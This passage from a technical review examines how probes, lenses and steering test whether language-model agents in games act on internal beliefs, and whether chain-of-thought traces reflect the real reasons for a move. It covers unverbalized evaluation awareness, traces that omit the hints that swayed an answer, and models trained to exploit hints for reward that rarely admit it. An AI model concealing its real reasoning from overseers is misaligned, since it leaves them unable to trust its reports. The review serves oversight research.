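where norm rescales the list and W is the model's own table for turning a final list into token scores.

Suppose that raising one activation by 0.01 raises the later score for "punish" by 0.03 on average. The slope is 3, so an activation of 2 adds 6 to the score, ignoring the rescaling. For every token in the vocabulary, the lens adds up these contributions from all 5,120 activations. A high rank means that activations like these tend to make the model say the word at some point, not necessarily next. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the average mostly reflects the next few tokens and a small number of influential positions.

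Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes what Gurnee and colleagues detected with the lens. To complete a sentence such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to work out that the country is France, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens can detect such intermediate steps, and swapping one for another in the activations changed the model's answer. In a task with two options, the activations at the end of the user's message represented whether to repeat the last choice or switch, before the model worked out which option that meant.

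Nanda replicated the core findings on another model and considers the lens useful for generating hypotheses, but expects it to produce many false positives. The lens reads only single tokens, and Barez and colleagues warn that its output is noisy in early layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

### Punishment and exploitation in the activations

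In round 17 the lens listed "exploit" and related words about 3% of the way into the trace, 605 tokens before the agent first wrote "exploit". Elsewhere in the trace, the lens listed the Chinese word for "retaliate" and fragments of "punish". Tirapongprasert and colleagues take this as evidence that unspoken reasoning came before written reasoning. But the lens ranks words by how strongly the activations promote them in later text, so we would expect roughly this result if the agent was about to raise the subject, and in this round it did write about both punishment and exploitation.

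The stronger claim is about words the agent never wrote. The researchers recorded the lens's top 20 tokens at each position in the traces and grouped the frequent ones into seven families. The table shows how often a family appeared in the lens during a round but nowhere in that round's trace.

| Family | Examples | Rounds with the words in the lens but not the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Self as victim | sucker, naive, vulnerable | 96.9% |
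| Exploitation | exploit, exploited | 73.9% |
| Punishment | punish, retaliate | 70.6% |
| Giving up | forever, permanent | 68.3% |
| Hedging | confused, unlikely | 47.4% |
| Risk | betray, gamble | 46.8% |
| Reciprocity | mutual, tit, forgive | 2.4% |

Requiring only one appearance in a whole round makes the test easy to pass. A trace of 4,000 tokens gives 80,000 places on the top-20 lists at each layer. If the model filled them at random from its 152,064 tokens, the nine words in the punishment family would appear between four and five times on average. The lists are not random, but testing a set of words unrelated to the game would have shown how much of the 70% to expect anyway, and the researchers report no such control.

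The missing control could matter a lot. Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, used the lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a small model. Prompts with conflicting sources made these words thousands of times more probable in the readout than plain facts did. But most of that increase remained when they kept the sentence template and made the sources agree, so most of it came from the grammar. The balance between refuting and supporting words still tracked the evidence when the template was the same. The model also seemed to suppress its verdict before the output layer, but when they let it write 12 more tokens, it stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases.

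An agent can also express an idea without using the word being searched for. If it writes "it is getting back at me", it has described retaliation, but a search for "retaliate" finds nothing. The high figure for "sucker" and "naive" may largely reflect how seldom the model uses those words.

Comparing opponents gives better evidence, because the prompt has the same template in every game. The researchers divided each trace into 40 equal parts and counted the parts in which each word family appeared. Exploitation words appeared in 13.9% of parts against the constant defector, whom nobody can exploit, and in 22.7% against the constant cooperator. Punishment words appeared in 70.4% against tit for tat and 68.4% against grim trigger, compared with 55.8% against the constant defector and 59.4% against the constant cooperator. So the readouts vary with the game. But punishment words were most common,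 at 74.2%, against the random opponent, which never punishes anyone. The researchers suggest that its unpredictability makes the agent think of punishment. The readouts might equally reflect the mixture of cooperation and defection in the record.

There is little direct evidence on how well the lens detects information that a model has but does not state. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add a symbol to its answer when it classified a prompt as a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They used the symbol as a label to check the lens against, scoring each readout by how often it ranked a prompt with the symbol above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The best of 22 readouts had a median score of 0.717 over four sets of prompts, and on one set it did no better than guessing.

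Even a perfect readout would not show whether the agent used the concept. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not remove any concept from the activations, but they suggest that future work do so at the point where the belief hardens. In round 17, that would mean suppressing "exploit" early in the trace and letting the agent continue. If the agent then usually kept its first guess and cooperated, while suppressing an unrelated word made no difference, the thought of exploitation would have helped cause the defection.

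## Reading and changing the model's internal states

Researchers can test whether an agent uses the information in its activations by changing them and checking whether its move changes. Several groups have done this in games, mostly with agents that write no reasoning.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe predicts a fact from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Researchers record the activations in many games whose hidden facts they know, adjust the weights until the sum predicts those facts as well as possible, and then test the probe on new games.

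Take an invented model with only two activations and a probe for whether the opponent will cooperate. Its score is

2 × (first activation) − (second activation),

and 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. Activations of (1, 3) give a score of −1, or a 27% chance that the opponent will cooperate.

The weights (2, −1) also define a direction along which a researcher can change the activations. Steering adds a chosen amount of this direction to the activations, projection ablation removes all of it, and clamping sets the amount to a fixed value. In the table, h is the list of activations, d is the direction scaled to length 1, and h·d is the amount of d in h.

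| Operation | Formula | Activations in the example | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (1, 3) | 27% |
| Steering, α = 1.12 | h + αd | (2, 2.5) | 82% |
| Projection ablation | h − (h·d)d | (1.4, 2.8) | 50% |
| Clamping, c = 1 | h − (h·d)d + cd | (2.29, 2.35) | 90% |

Each edit shifts the model's internal state along the direction defined by the probe's weights, so the probe's output is bound to change. The experiment is informative only if the researcher also checks whether the model's move changes.

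The logit lens, the simpler predecessor of the Jacobian lens, needs no training because it applies the model's own output step directly to a middle layer. Comparing only the scores for "Cooperate" and "Defect" gives a probability of cooperating at each layer. At the last layer, this probability is the model's real output, but readings from earlier layers are less reliable.

### Why decoding a fact does not show that the model uses it

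An agent's activations contain much information that does not affect its next move. For example, if the prompt lists the opponent's past moves, a probe can usually recover them whether or not the agent uses them to choose its move.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of the last 12 or fewer tokens of reasoning predicted how settled the agent's next action was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But steering the same activations towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, and a random direction of equal size worked just as well. The experiment covered only some layers and directions, and the researchers knew of no direction that did work in this model, so a better-chosen edit might have succeeded.

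A changed move is also inconclusive, because steering strongly enough in any direction can disrupt a model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore compares steering along a probe's direction with steering along random directions perpendicular to it. If both change answers equally often, the changes probably come from disruption.

### Internal and verbal beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games:

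- **Matrix games.** These have the same form as the prisoner's dilemma, but with random payoffs between 0 and 10. The opponent plays A or B with fixed probabilities that the agent has to infer.
- **Generalised Kuhn poker.** Three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the remaining players wins.
- **The Chameleon.** Three of four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and they then vote on who does not know the word.

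The researchers compared the agent's internal and verbal beliefs about each of five hidden facts. The internal belief is a linear probe's prediction from the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the agent acts. The verbal belief is the model's answer when asked. Internal beliefs were more accurate for four of the facts: the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the uninformed player. Verbal beliefs were more accurate for the secret word, but in that case the researchers used a cruder readout of the internal belief, which they had not trained on the task.

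The comparison favours the probes because, in the matrix games, each probe learned from 2,600 games with the correct answers supplied, while the model had to answer without this training. A probe might also work out the fact itself from information the model has only copied. To check, the researchers trained a second linear predictor on the moves and payoffs in the prompt. This predictor did no better than chance on the equilibrium, so the model had evidently done some of the computation needed to find it. But the predictor came close to the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is roughly the share of past rounds in which the opponent played A.

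The researchers also examined how beliefs change with new evidence. Suppose the opponent is one of two types, which play A 28% and 63% of the time. Seeing one A multiplies the odds of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25, so a 50% belief in that type should rise to 69%. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

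### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether internal beliefs affect moves by steering the models along the probe's weights. They first measured how an agent plays when the opponent really has a different strategy. Then, without changing the prompt, they steered the agent towards believing that the opponent had that strategy, and checked whether its play moved closer to what they had measured.

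Suppose an agent plays A 80% of the time, but would play it 30% of the time against the other opponent. If steering lowers the probability to 70%, the trial counts as a success, even though the change is only a fifth of the difference between 80% and 30%. By this measure, steering succeeded in about 70% of matrix-game trials, compared with 50% by chance. It did no better than chance for gpt-oss in Kuhn poker or for any model in The Chameleon, where the direction came from the cruder readout. The beliefs decoded in the matrix games therefore have some influence on moves, but the success rate does not measure how much.

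A second test leaves the activations alone and calculates what an agent would earn by acting on its decoded belief. Suppose A pays 6 against A and 2 against B, while B pays 3 and 5. If the decoded belief gives the opponent a 70% chance of playing A, the expected payoffs are

A: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8
B: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6.

An agent that plays A 60% of the time earns 4.32 on average, so always playing A would gain it 0.48.

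Best-responding to its internal belief would have raised Llama's payoff in about 95% of games. This figure includes very small gains, so the average payoffs are more informative. Llama's own play took its average payoff 34.4% of the way from random to perfect play. Acting on its internal beliefs would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance. Sobotka and colleagues call this shortfall the belief–action gap.

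Part of the gap comes from a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, the agents often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was best, they gave B a much lower probability. They still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

### Does the model use the direction that the probe found?

There are two possible explanations when steering has only a weak effect on the model's moves. The model may hold an accurate belief but use it poorly when choosing a move, or it may choose its move using a different representation that overlaps only partly with the probe's direction.

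Sobotka and colleagues reply that the payoff result holds in either case, because it involves no steering. They add that every later part of the model begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so whatever a linear probe can read is also available to the model. If the move depends on another representation that lacks this accurate information, they regard that as one way the gap arises.

This answers the objection to the claim that the agents could have played better with the information they had, but it doesn't show that they held a belief about the opponent and failed to act on it. The opponent's strategy is close to a count of its past moves, so playing the best response to that count would probably have produced much of the same gain.

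The agent also needs no belief about its opponent in half of the games, because with independently drawn payoffs one action is better against both of the opponent's moves half the time. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 rather than 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 rather than 4.4 if it plays B. An agent that chooses A has misread the payoffs or followed its preference for the letter A. A cleaner test would use only games in which the best action depends on the opponent's move.

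The agents' play also did not match their decoded beliefs as the inference got harder. In one version, the agent had to work out each opponent type's strategy from a payoff matrix. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in that version, more often than in the easier ones, even though the opponent's type was hardest to decode there. Its good moves evidently did not depend on the belief that the probe was meant to detect.

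### Beliefs written into the prompt

When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the agents' action probabilities changed considerably. They conclude that written beliefs influence actions more strongly than internal ones do. The written beliefs also reduced the agents' preference for A but did not consistently raise payoffs.

This is relevant to reasoning traces because an agent reads the beliefs it has written in its trace before acting. But the experiment does not compare equal changes in belief. Steering shifted a belief along one direction, while the written version added a statement to the prompt, and any added statement might alter the probabilities. A fairer comparison would change the same belief by the same amount with both methods and include an irrelevant statement as a control.

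The main matrix-game prompt also forbade written reasoning, requiring the agent to answer with only the letter of its action. The belief–action gap in these models was therefore measured without written reasoning, and it may be smaller in agents that reason first.

Results from closed models support that possibility. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote in a scratchpad before answering, gave more accurate verbal beliefs in almost all the tests and largely stopped favoring one letter. Claude's traces stated its beliefs about the opponent's strategy. But GPT-5.4 mini had only a small gap even without a scratchpad. Best-responding to its verbal belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better models rather than the scratchpad. The researchers could not probe any of these models because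 their developers do not release the activations.

### Cooperation with and without reasoning

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning. Each model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs from the earlier worked example. The table gives the average distance from the single-round Nash equilibrium, which is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. If both cooperate at the same rate, the distance is twice that rate.

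| Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one word | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Think step by step first | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Reason privately if you wish | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

Without reasoning, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run. Step-by-step reasoning moved all three towards defection, but by different amounts. Llama-3-70B almost always defected, while Qwen2.5-32B varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The optional private reasoning had a smaller and less predictable effect.

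The prompt may have contributed to this shift because it included the statement "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal", where Pareto optimal means that neither player can do better without the other doing worse. An agent that reasons might follow the first half of that statement. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that removing the statement made little difference, but they tested this only on agents that answered in one word, so the statement could still explain much of the effect of reasoning.

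They describe full cooperation as a failure to play the equilibrium. But each agent's goal in the prompt is to maximise its total payoff over many rounds, with no stated last round. Two agents that always cooperate earn 150 each over 50 rounds, while two that always defect earn 50 each. The larger models' cooperation also depended on what the opponent did. They stopped cooperating very quickly when they played Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defects. The distances of 0.07 to 0.09 in those games mean that the larger model could have made only about three cooperative moves.

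### A direction that shifts the choice

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to track the probability of cooperation across the models' layers. They averaged the results over 50 prompts in which both players had defected for 5 to 24 rounds. In Llama-3-8B, defection was more likely than cooperation through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 near the end, but fell to 0.39 in the last layer. In Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the probability of cooperation also peaked late, at 0.97, but ended at 0.82 and 0.59, respectively.

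The paper wrongly reports that these final values rank the models in the same order as their play with step-by-step reasoning. It treats Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but that distance means full defection. The model with the highest final probability of cooperating defected most after reasoning.

For the causal test, they computed a direction in layer 22 of Llama-3-8B from the average difference in activations between contrasting prompts. They clamped the activation along this direction at the last prompt position and measured the model's preference between the two words. As they raised the clamped value from −30 to +30, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model's text stayed fluent. Steering along the same direction at all positions had similar effects, but strong steering made the model repeat itself.

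The control results make the direction look less special:

| Direction | Probability of cooperating, clamped to −30 | Clamped to +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Three new extractions | 0.020 to 0.048 | 0.081 to 0.506 |
| First random direction | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Second random direction | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Third random direction | 0.858 | 0.038 |

The original direction had the largest effect, but the third random direction moved the preference almost as far. It moved the preference the opposite way, which does not matter because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. When the researchers extracted the direction again from new prompts, the result was almost perpendicular to the original, and clamping it had a much weaker effect. The original direction can clearly control the model's preference between the words, but the evidence that it is the direction the model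 normally relies on is weak.

The experiment also stops before the agent would start reasoning. The researchers prompt the model to think step by step, but they read the next-token scores for "Cooperate" and "Defect" immediately after the prompt. When the model was left to continue without any intervention, its output began "Please respond with your answer. I", which is not a move. The experiment does not test whether clamping would change what the agent does after a full trace or whether the trace would override it.

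### Changing the words on the actions

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the game's surface features in stages while keeping its incentives the same. The table gives the cooperation rate when the agents answered in one word.

| Version of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the equilibrium statement | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
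| Presented as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task with rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. When the researchers renamed the actions, cooperation fell to about half or less. The late rise in the logit lens, which they examined in Llama-3-8B, also disappeared. Llama-3-8B's play depended more on the framing, since it defected in the named game but often cooperated when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task.

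In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The labels therefore strongly affect these agents' choices, even though they don't change the payoffs. If an agent wrote a trace, it might justify cooperation by its long-run benefits without mentioning the label. Renaming the actions would show whether that explanation left out the label's effect.

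The clamped direction's relation to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" is less clear, because the researchers clamped it only in prompts that used those words. They also steered along it in the stag hunt, where two players earn most by hunting a stag together but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Steering toward "cooperation" made the model favour the hare. This suggests that the direction represents more than the word "Defect", as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue, but also that "cooperation" is a poor name for it.

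### Letting the game continue after an intervention

In a repeated game, changing one move also changes what both agents see in the next round. An experiment that replays single decisions from a fixed record misses this effect.

Suppose two agents play tit for tat for ten rounds, and an intervention makes one of them defect in round 3. If the researcher keeps the rest of the record fixed, that agent switches actions twice, once to defect and once to return to cooperation. If the game continues from the altered move, the other agent retaliates in round 4, the first defects in response in round 5, and they alternate defections until the end. The two agents then switch actions at 15 of their 18 combined transitions between rounds, compared with 2 when the record is fixed.

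*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used both kinds of experiment. The agents ran on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Before every move in some games, the agents sent each other short, non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk. They then had to answer with only A or B, so they wrote no reasoning about their choice.

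Without messages, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, and many alternated. Messages lowered the rate to 18.9%. They made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five.

The researchers first edited the messages in fixed records. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated text, with facts such as the colour of the sky, lowered the rate by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 points when labelled as the partner's message. The agent's own earlier message lowered the rate by 4.7 points. That message is the closest thing in this experiment to a reasoning trace because the agent wrote it before acting, although the prompt told agents not to reveal their chosen action in it.

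Lorè and colleagues compared the model's activations after two kinds of partner message, one proposing mutual benefit and the other announcing a selfish aim. They balanced the examples so that the partner's latest move could not explain the difference. They then used projection ablation to remove the direction of this difference whenever an agent chose an action, but not when it wrote a message. For each layer, they ran 60 pairs of prisoner's dilemma games, applying the ablation in one game of each pair.

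| Layer (of 28) | Change in switching, Qwen 2.5 7B | Change in switching, Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | +1.6 points | −5.0 points |
| 20 | +9.9 | +58.1 |
| 22 | +64.0 | +52.0 |
| 24 | +36.5 | +13.3 |
| 26 | −3.4 | +30.6 |
| 28 | +7.6 | +1.9 |

The increases at layers 20, 22 and 24 were statistically significant in both models, as was the one at layer 26 in Falcon. At layer 22, Qwen's rate of switching rose from 6% to 70%. Its average uncertainty was equivalent to giving one action a probability of about 97%, so its choices were not random. It had gone back to alternating confidently, much as it did when playing without messages.

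Despite that resemblance, Falcon's results suggest that the ablation did more than cancel the effect of the messages. Falcon's rate must have reached at least 58% at layer 20, above the 52% it showed without messages in the main experiment. Lorè and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with random directions, so they claim only that these games are sensitive to removing this component. The meaning of the direction is also uncertain, because the two kinds of message differ in the action they favour as well as in their tone.

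### Combining internal changes with text edits

Interventions on a model's internal states can test influences that never appear in its text, even in agents that write nothing. They can also change what a model computes without changing its words. However, an internal edit is harder to interpret than a sentence inserted into a reasoning trace, because the meaning of a direction in the model's internal states depends on the examples used to find it.

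None of these three game studies changes both an agent's reasoning trace and its activations in the same decision. Sobotka and colleagues wrote beliefs into prompts and steered activations in separate experiments. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the game's wording in one experiment and clamped activations in another. Lorè and colleagues edited messages and ablated activations on separate sets of games.

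Work outside games has come closer to testing whether reasoning causes decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered a signal that was present before a model began to reason, which changed both its chain of thought and its decision to call a software tool. Steering along an unrelated direction of similar size changed none of the decisions. But because the chain of thought and the decision changed together, the result does not show whether the new reasoning caused the new decision.

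*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) trained models to write down the running state of a simple system as they applied a series of operations to it. The researchers then changed the activations that represented one written state and left the text as it was. The models continued from the altered state, and their results changed correctly when the next operation changed, so the edit had done more than push them towards a particular answer. Mouseli and Moayedi swapped passages of reasoning, which changes both the words and the activations computed from them. This experiment shows that the activations can be made to represent a different state from the one in the text.

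A similar test could build on the finding of Tirapongprasert and colleagues that an agent's stated belief about its opponent tends to change before its choice. An experimenter could have an agent reason about a tit-for-tat opponent, once normally and once while steered towards believing that the opponent always defects. Each trace would then go back into the agent with and without the steering, and the agent would have to act at once. With invented rates of cooperation, the results might be:

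| | Trace written normally | Trace written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering during the action | 80% | 35% |
| Steering during the action | 70% | 20% |

The internal belief lowers cooperation by 60 points in total. Steering only the action, with the normal trace kept, lowers it by 10 points, which is the direct effect. The other 50 points come from the change in the trace, so in this example the belief changes the move mostly by changing what the agent writes.

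## Limits of causal claims drawn from reasoning traces

Agents often give more than one reason for a move. If either of two reasons would have been enough, an experimenter who deletes them one at a time may conclude that neither mattered.

### When either reason is enough

Suppose an agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma writes two sentences before it defects:

1. "The opponent kept cooperating after I defected, so it won't punish me."
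2. "This is the last round, so it can't punish me."

An experimenter tests the agent with both sentences, each one alone, and neither, and asks for the move immediately so that the agent cannot restore a missing sentence. The first column of figures below shows how often this agent defects. The other two columns are for invented agents that also defect 95% of the time with the full trace but combine their reasons differently.

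| Sentences left in the trace | Either is enough | Effects add up | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| First only | 90% | 57.5% | 25% |
| Second only | 90% | 57.5% | 25% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For the first agent, deleting one sentence lowers the rate by 5 points. With 100 replays of each version, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the experimenter would probably miss this effect. Deleting both sentences lowers the rate by 75 points and usually changes the move.

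Joint deletion measures the combined effect of the two sentences but not each one's share. Researchers can calculate these shares with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a coalition's gains among its members. The experimenter starts from the trace without the sentences, adds them back in every possible order, and averages the change from adding each one. For the first agent, either sentence raises defection by 70 points (from 20 to 90) if added first and by 5 points (from 90 to 95) if added second, an average of 37.5. The two averages add up to the joint effect of 75 points.

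The average is also 37.5 for the other two agents, although deleting one sentence would lower their rates by 37.5 and 70 points. So the average hides how the reasons combine. A second number recovers this:

interaction = both − first only − second only + neither.

It is −65 points when either reason is enough, 0 when the effects add up, and +65 when both are needed.

Testing every combination of sentences is difficult because a trace of 20 sentences has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing only pairs takes 190 joint deletions, but a third sufficient reason would mask the pair's effect just as the second reason masked the first's. Sampling 200 random orders instead would take at most 3,802 readings of the agent's choice, and the margin of error for the first agent's two sentences would be about 4.5 points if the other 18 had no effect. Most of the shortened traces would be texts that the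 model would never have written, so the problem of unnatural edits applies here too.

Resampling can also miss a reason the agent acted on. Suppose the original trace gives only one reason to defect, and the agent thinks of the last round whenever the sentence giving that reason is missing. If the experimenter cuts the trace before that sentence and lets the agent continue, the agent thinks of the last round and defects anyway. The resilience score of Macar and colleagues would not catch this, because it measures whether the same idea comes back, and here a different idea replaces it. The sentence would score close to zero even though the agent acted on it in the original trace.

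The prompt can also still contain the reason for a move. After both sentences are deleted, the record of earlier rounds still shows that the opponent never retaliates, and the agent may act on this without writing anything. If deleting both sentences doesn't change the move, the experimenter has to change the record as well.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

Researchers plant an influence in the prompt to test whether the trace leaves it out. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with added features that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the answer positions of worked examples or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

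A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, treats this comparison as a test of the simple causal diagram in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. The post argues that the comparison holds the trace approximately constant, since none of the traces mentions the feature, and yet the answer changes. But traces that all omit the feature can still differ in other ways. A trace that ends in a different answer usually contains reasoning for that answer, so the feature may have changed the answer by changing the reasoning. Macar and colleagues found this kind of influence when they took traces that had been written with a hint in the prompt but didn't mention it, and inserted them into prompts without the hint.

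Yanda Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a standard test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and, when the hint influenced the answer, checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. According to Young, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and traces that left out the hint tended to be longer. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit such hints for reward, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

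Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or 29% of the hinted runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

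These rates depend heavily on the method used to measure them. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which a user suggests an answer, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each question also has only one run without a hint, so some of the changed answers may have been so close that any added text would have changed them.

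Young also searched for keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their output. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the trace. A keyword match also shows only that the model mentioned the hint, perhaps to dismiss it.

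Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that where and how a cue about preferences reaches the model also matters. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), hints towards a wrong answer on medical questions moved Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to that answer in 72–82% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time and the other two almost never did.

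*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to calling a trace unfaithful whenever it omits a hint, because doing so assumes that a model's computation can be written out cleanly as a series of steps. The objection is fair as far as causation goes, since an argument in the trace can cause a move even if an unmentioned hint prompted the argument. But finding out what the agent would have done without the hint still requires removing it from the prompt.

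### Useful text with invalid steps

Writing a trace can also help a model reach the right answer although the steps do not justify it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this happens in artificial word problems that a program can check line by line. In one of them, each manatee has 18 ilea, a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The model has to find the number of organs in the marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts:

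- manatees in the marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: 21
- organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
- organs in the marsh: 16 × 21 = 336, which becomes 14.

Suppose a trace adds the ilea to the number of *manatees* to get the organs per manatee. That number is also 21, so every figure stays the same and the answer is right. But the step makes no sense, and the program marks the trace as invalid.

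The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch, using only valid traces and problems of up to 15 operations. They then gave it longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of those invalid traces contained no errors of form or arithmetic, so a reader could have found the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

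Some of the correct answers that came with invalid traces were probably lucky. Anything multiplied by 0 is 0, so a program that always answers 0 is right about 15% of the time. At 23 operations, the model gave a wrong answer, an invalid trace, or both on 2,470 of 4,096 problems. If always answering 0 works as well on those problems as on the rest, it would get about 370 right, roughly half as many as the 750 the model answered correctly with invalid traces.

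An invalid trace may also have caused its answer. In the manatee example, a model that actually added the numbers it had written would get 14 because of its trace, even though the trace contains a faulty step. Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure causal faithfulness, so their figures do not measure how often reasoning is unfaithful.

They also trained models on damaged traces, always paired with the correct answers. In the scrambled versions, the words of the opening sentences are in random order and the later sentences are intact. The table gives the share of the models' answers that were correct.

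| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% |

The models trained on scrambled text learned to write scrambled text, so none of their traces passed the check. On the longer problems they still did far better than the model without traces. Text can therefore help a model without being a readable argument, although the scrambling here kept the names and numbers and left most sentences intact. The model that wrote no trace got 88% of the familiar problems right, so most of those problems do not need one. This weakens Puduppully and colleagues' argument that traces from other problems are "pure ritual", which rests on the model getting 82% of the familiar problems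 right while writing them.

Readers may also infer planning from a trace that does not show it. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on these problems compute only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence that the models plan. However, the question in the training problems was always about the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity in problems of 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more distractions. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the last quantity. They conclude that the models avoid unnecessary steps because of how the questions are posed. That conclusion is too strong, since over 90% of the correct traces still had no unnecessary steps, but the test does show that part of what looked like planning was a learned pattern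 of working towards the last quantity.

### The dispute over reading traces

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Researchers disagree about whether they should be used this way, but the two sides are mostly answering different questions. The first section distinguished four: whether a trace is plausible, whether writing one changes the action, whether its content changes the action, and whether the reasons stated in it are the real ones.

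Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that a trace which sounds like a person thinking gives users no reason to trust the answer. In one of their studies, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, right or wrong, when they also saw a trace or a summary. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that writing a trace improves performance, but they explicitly leave aside how the text helps the model. They reject treating a plausible trace as a true explanation, without denying that its content affects the answer.

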